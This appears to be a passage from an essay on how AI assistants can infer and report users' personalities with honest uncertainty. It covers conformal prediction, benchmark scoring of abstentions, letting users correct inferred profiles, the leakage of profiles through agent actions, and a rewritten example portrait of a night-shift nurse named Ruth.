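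The annotators judged dialogues about topics like sweet or savoury food, and they might feel differently about questions on their own fears. Constant questions would also be tiresome. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for assistants that act without being asked, suggests letting users set an "asking budget" and having the assistant ask only when the consequences are substantial. Otherwise, the assistant could choose the option that is easiest to reverse. For instance, if it isn't sure whether Ruth wants a gentle email, it can write one and offer a blunter draft.

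The wording of a question affects how useful the answer is as evidence. "Do you avoid conflict?" is a leading question, so Ruth's agreement would prove little. The assistant would learn more by asking "What happened the last time you disagreed with someone at work?", because Ruth would then describe an event, giving it new evidence to weigh.

Sometimes the right answer is "I don't know." But an assistant can avoid errors by declining to answer, so testers should report how often it declined as well as how accurate its answers were. *ConfidenceBench* treats a refusal to answer a four-choice question as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. For claims about people, testers could treat "I don't know" as a forecast equal to the base rate. An assistant would then improve its score by answering only if its forecast was better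 than the base rate.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

An assistant can give a range instead of a single guess or no answer. Conformal prediction is a method for building ranges that contain the right answer a chosen percentage of the time, often 90%.

Suppose 99 people have chatted with an assistant and then taken a questionnaire that rates their anxiety as low, medium or high. For each person, the assistant estimated the probability of each level. A tester subtracts the probability it gave the correct level from 1, so worse forecasts get higher scores. The tester then sorts the 99 scores and finds that the 90th smallest is 0.85. For later users, the assistant reports every level it gives a probability of at least 0.15. If it gives Ruth 0.1 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.4 for high, it reports "medium or high".

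The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that Ruth is like a random addition to the group. Her score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her set contains the correct level. This holds even if the assistant's probabilities are poor, but poor probabilities usually make the sets larger, and a set containing all three levels gives no information about which one is correct.

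The guarantee is an average over people, and it can fail for a particular group. If night-shift nurses are a tenth of users, the sets could be right for 45% of the nurses and 95% of everyone else, and still be right for 90% of users overall. The assumption fails if the 99 people wrote essays about themselves while Ruth asks for help with emails, or if the company replaces the model without repeating the procedure. The guarantee covers what the questionnaire would show about Ruth, which may differ from what she is like.

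In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the method in a system that builds a "digital twin", a chatbot that imitates its user. They tested its personality estimates on Reddit posts and essays, aiming for 90% coverage, and the sets contained the right answer 92.1% to 97.6% of the time. Where they had enough data, they calibrated each trait separately, so that good coverage for extraversion couldn't make up for poor coverage for neuroticism. An assistant could also calibrate its judgments about facts separately from those about motives.

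The sets contained between 2.3 and 2.9 bins on average, but Lin and colleagues don't give the total number of bins. An average of 2.9 would be informative out of ten bins but almost useless out of three. Coverage well above 90% also suggests that some sets were larger than necessary.

The method did little for accuracy. With GPT-5.4 reading the Reddit posts, the full system reduced the calibration error from 0.109 to 0.071, but it reduced the average error of the estimates only from 0.268 to 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the essays, where each writer was scored as either 0 or 1 on a trait, the average error was 0.438, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0.5. The estimates contained little information, which conformal prediction can reveal but not correct.

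Each test also used a single text, so the results don't show what happens when a system updates its estimate over months of chats. The coverage figures are for essays drawn from a pool of strangers, so they may not hold for Ruth's hundredth chat.

### Letting the user correct the profile

Only the user can find some mistakes. One person in the email study traced a confident, false statement to a phishing message, which the system had treated as a sign of their interests. No calibration procedure would have caught that mistake, but the person saw it at once.

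Monteiro and colleagues recommend letting users accept or reject each inference before the assistant uses it. After that, users should be able to correct an inference, restrict who can use it or let it expire. For example, someone wrongly described as an actor needs a correction, while someone whose health problem the system has guessed correctly may want a restriction.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports similar wishes among 18 people in China. Some wanted to approve notes before the system stored them, to see what it had inferred and how confident it was, and to know when a new memory replaced an old one. But one participant had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it, and another doubted that deleting a note removed it from the company's database. An editing page can't protect people who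 don't visit it, and approving every note would soon become a chore. A sensible compromise is to ask for approval only for inferences about character, ability or health, and to store notes about matters such as file formats without asking.

A correction should also change what the assistant does. If Ruth rejects the note "prefers to avoid conflict", the software should stop using it, record her denial with its date, and keep the same inference from the same messages out of the next summary. She is entitled to have the assistant stop acting on the note, even though her denial doesn't prove it was false.

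Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an assistant's choices can reveal a user's profile even when nobody outside can read the assistant's records. For example, an assistant that keeps picking vegetarian restaurants and caterers when nobody has mentioned diet reveals something about what it has stored. Filtering the assistant's replies left much of this information exposed, and stricter controls made the personalisation less useful.

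Such choices reveal the assistant's profile of the user, which may be wrong. If Ruth's assistant negotiates with her landlord and gives way at every step because of a note about conflict, the landlord could conclude that she is easy to push around. Careful wording to Ruth wouldn't prevent this, so the assistant's uncertainty about the profile has to affect what it does on her behalf as well as what it tells her.

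### Does hedging make feedback useless?

An assistant could follow this advice badly by hedging everything it says. If every sentence contains "perhaps", Ruth can't tell a claim that is 55% likely to be true from one that is 95% likely, and she learns nothing she could act on. People often ask for honest feedback because their friends are too tactful to give it, and a cautious assistant could fail them in the same way while appearing responsible.

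Many of the most useful things an assistant can say need no hedge. Suppose Ruth shows it a message to her manager about the rota, and it replies, "You apologise three times and never say what you want changed." This is blunt, but she can check it by rereading the message. It also shows her what to fix, which "You're afraid of conflict" does not. One participant in the screen study wanted to hide statements about ability, even true ones, and see only the suggestions.

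An assistant that reports specific observations still has to judge which ones to mention. Some people also want an interpretation. Another participant in the same study felt "so validated" when the system detected stress about unread messages. For these users, the assistant can state what it observed without hedging, then offer one interpretation, with its likelihood and the best alternative explanation. Ruth can then see that only the interpretation is uncertain.

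### A portrait rewritten

Here is the kind of answer Ruth might get today if she asked what she is like:

> You're a deeply caring person who is afraid of conflict. You're anxious, especially at night, and you hide it behind politeness. You have a gift for mathematics, and you'll pass your exam in January.

The same chats could support this one:

> Between April and July you asked me three times to make a message to a colleague less blunt. In one of those chats you said Dawn had had a rotten month. In August you told me you'd argued with your ward manager about the rota, so I don't think the messages show that you avoid conflict in general. You also put off calling your landlord for two weeks, and I don't know why. I can't tell how anxious you are. You often write to me at night, but you work nights. The derivation you showed me in October was correct, but I don't know whether you worked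 it out alone, so I can't infer much from it about your ability or your chances in January. If you'd like a better idea, I can set you four new problems without hints.

The second version drops "deeply caring" as well as the criticisms, because one considerate message doesn't show that Ruth is kinder than most people. It gives the date or source of nearly everything it asserts, and it includes the argument that counts against the obvious reading of her messages. It is also more than twice as long. If she had asked in passing, one sentence would be enough: "You've asked me to soften several messages, but you've also stood up to your manager, so I wouldn't say you avoid conflict."
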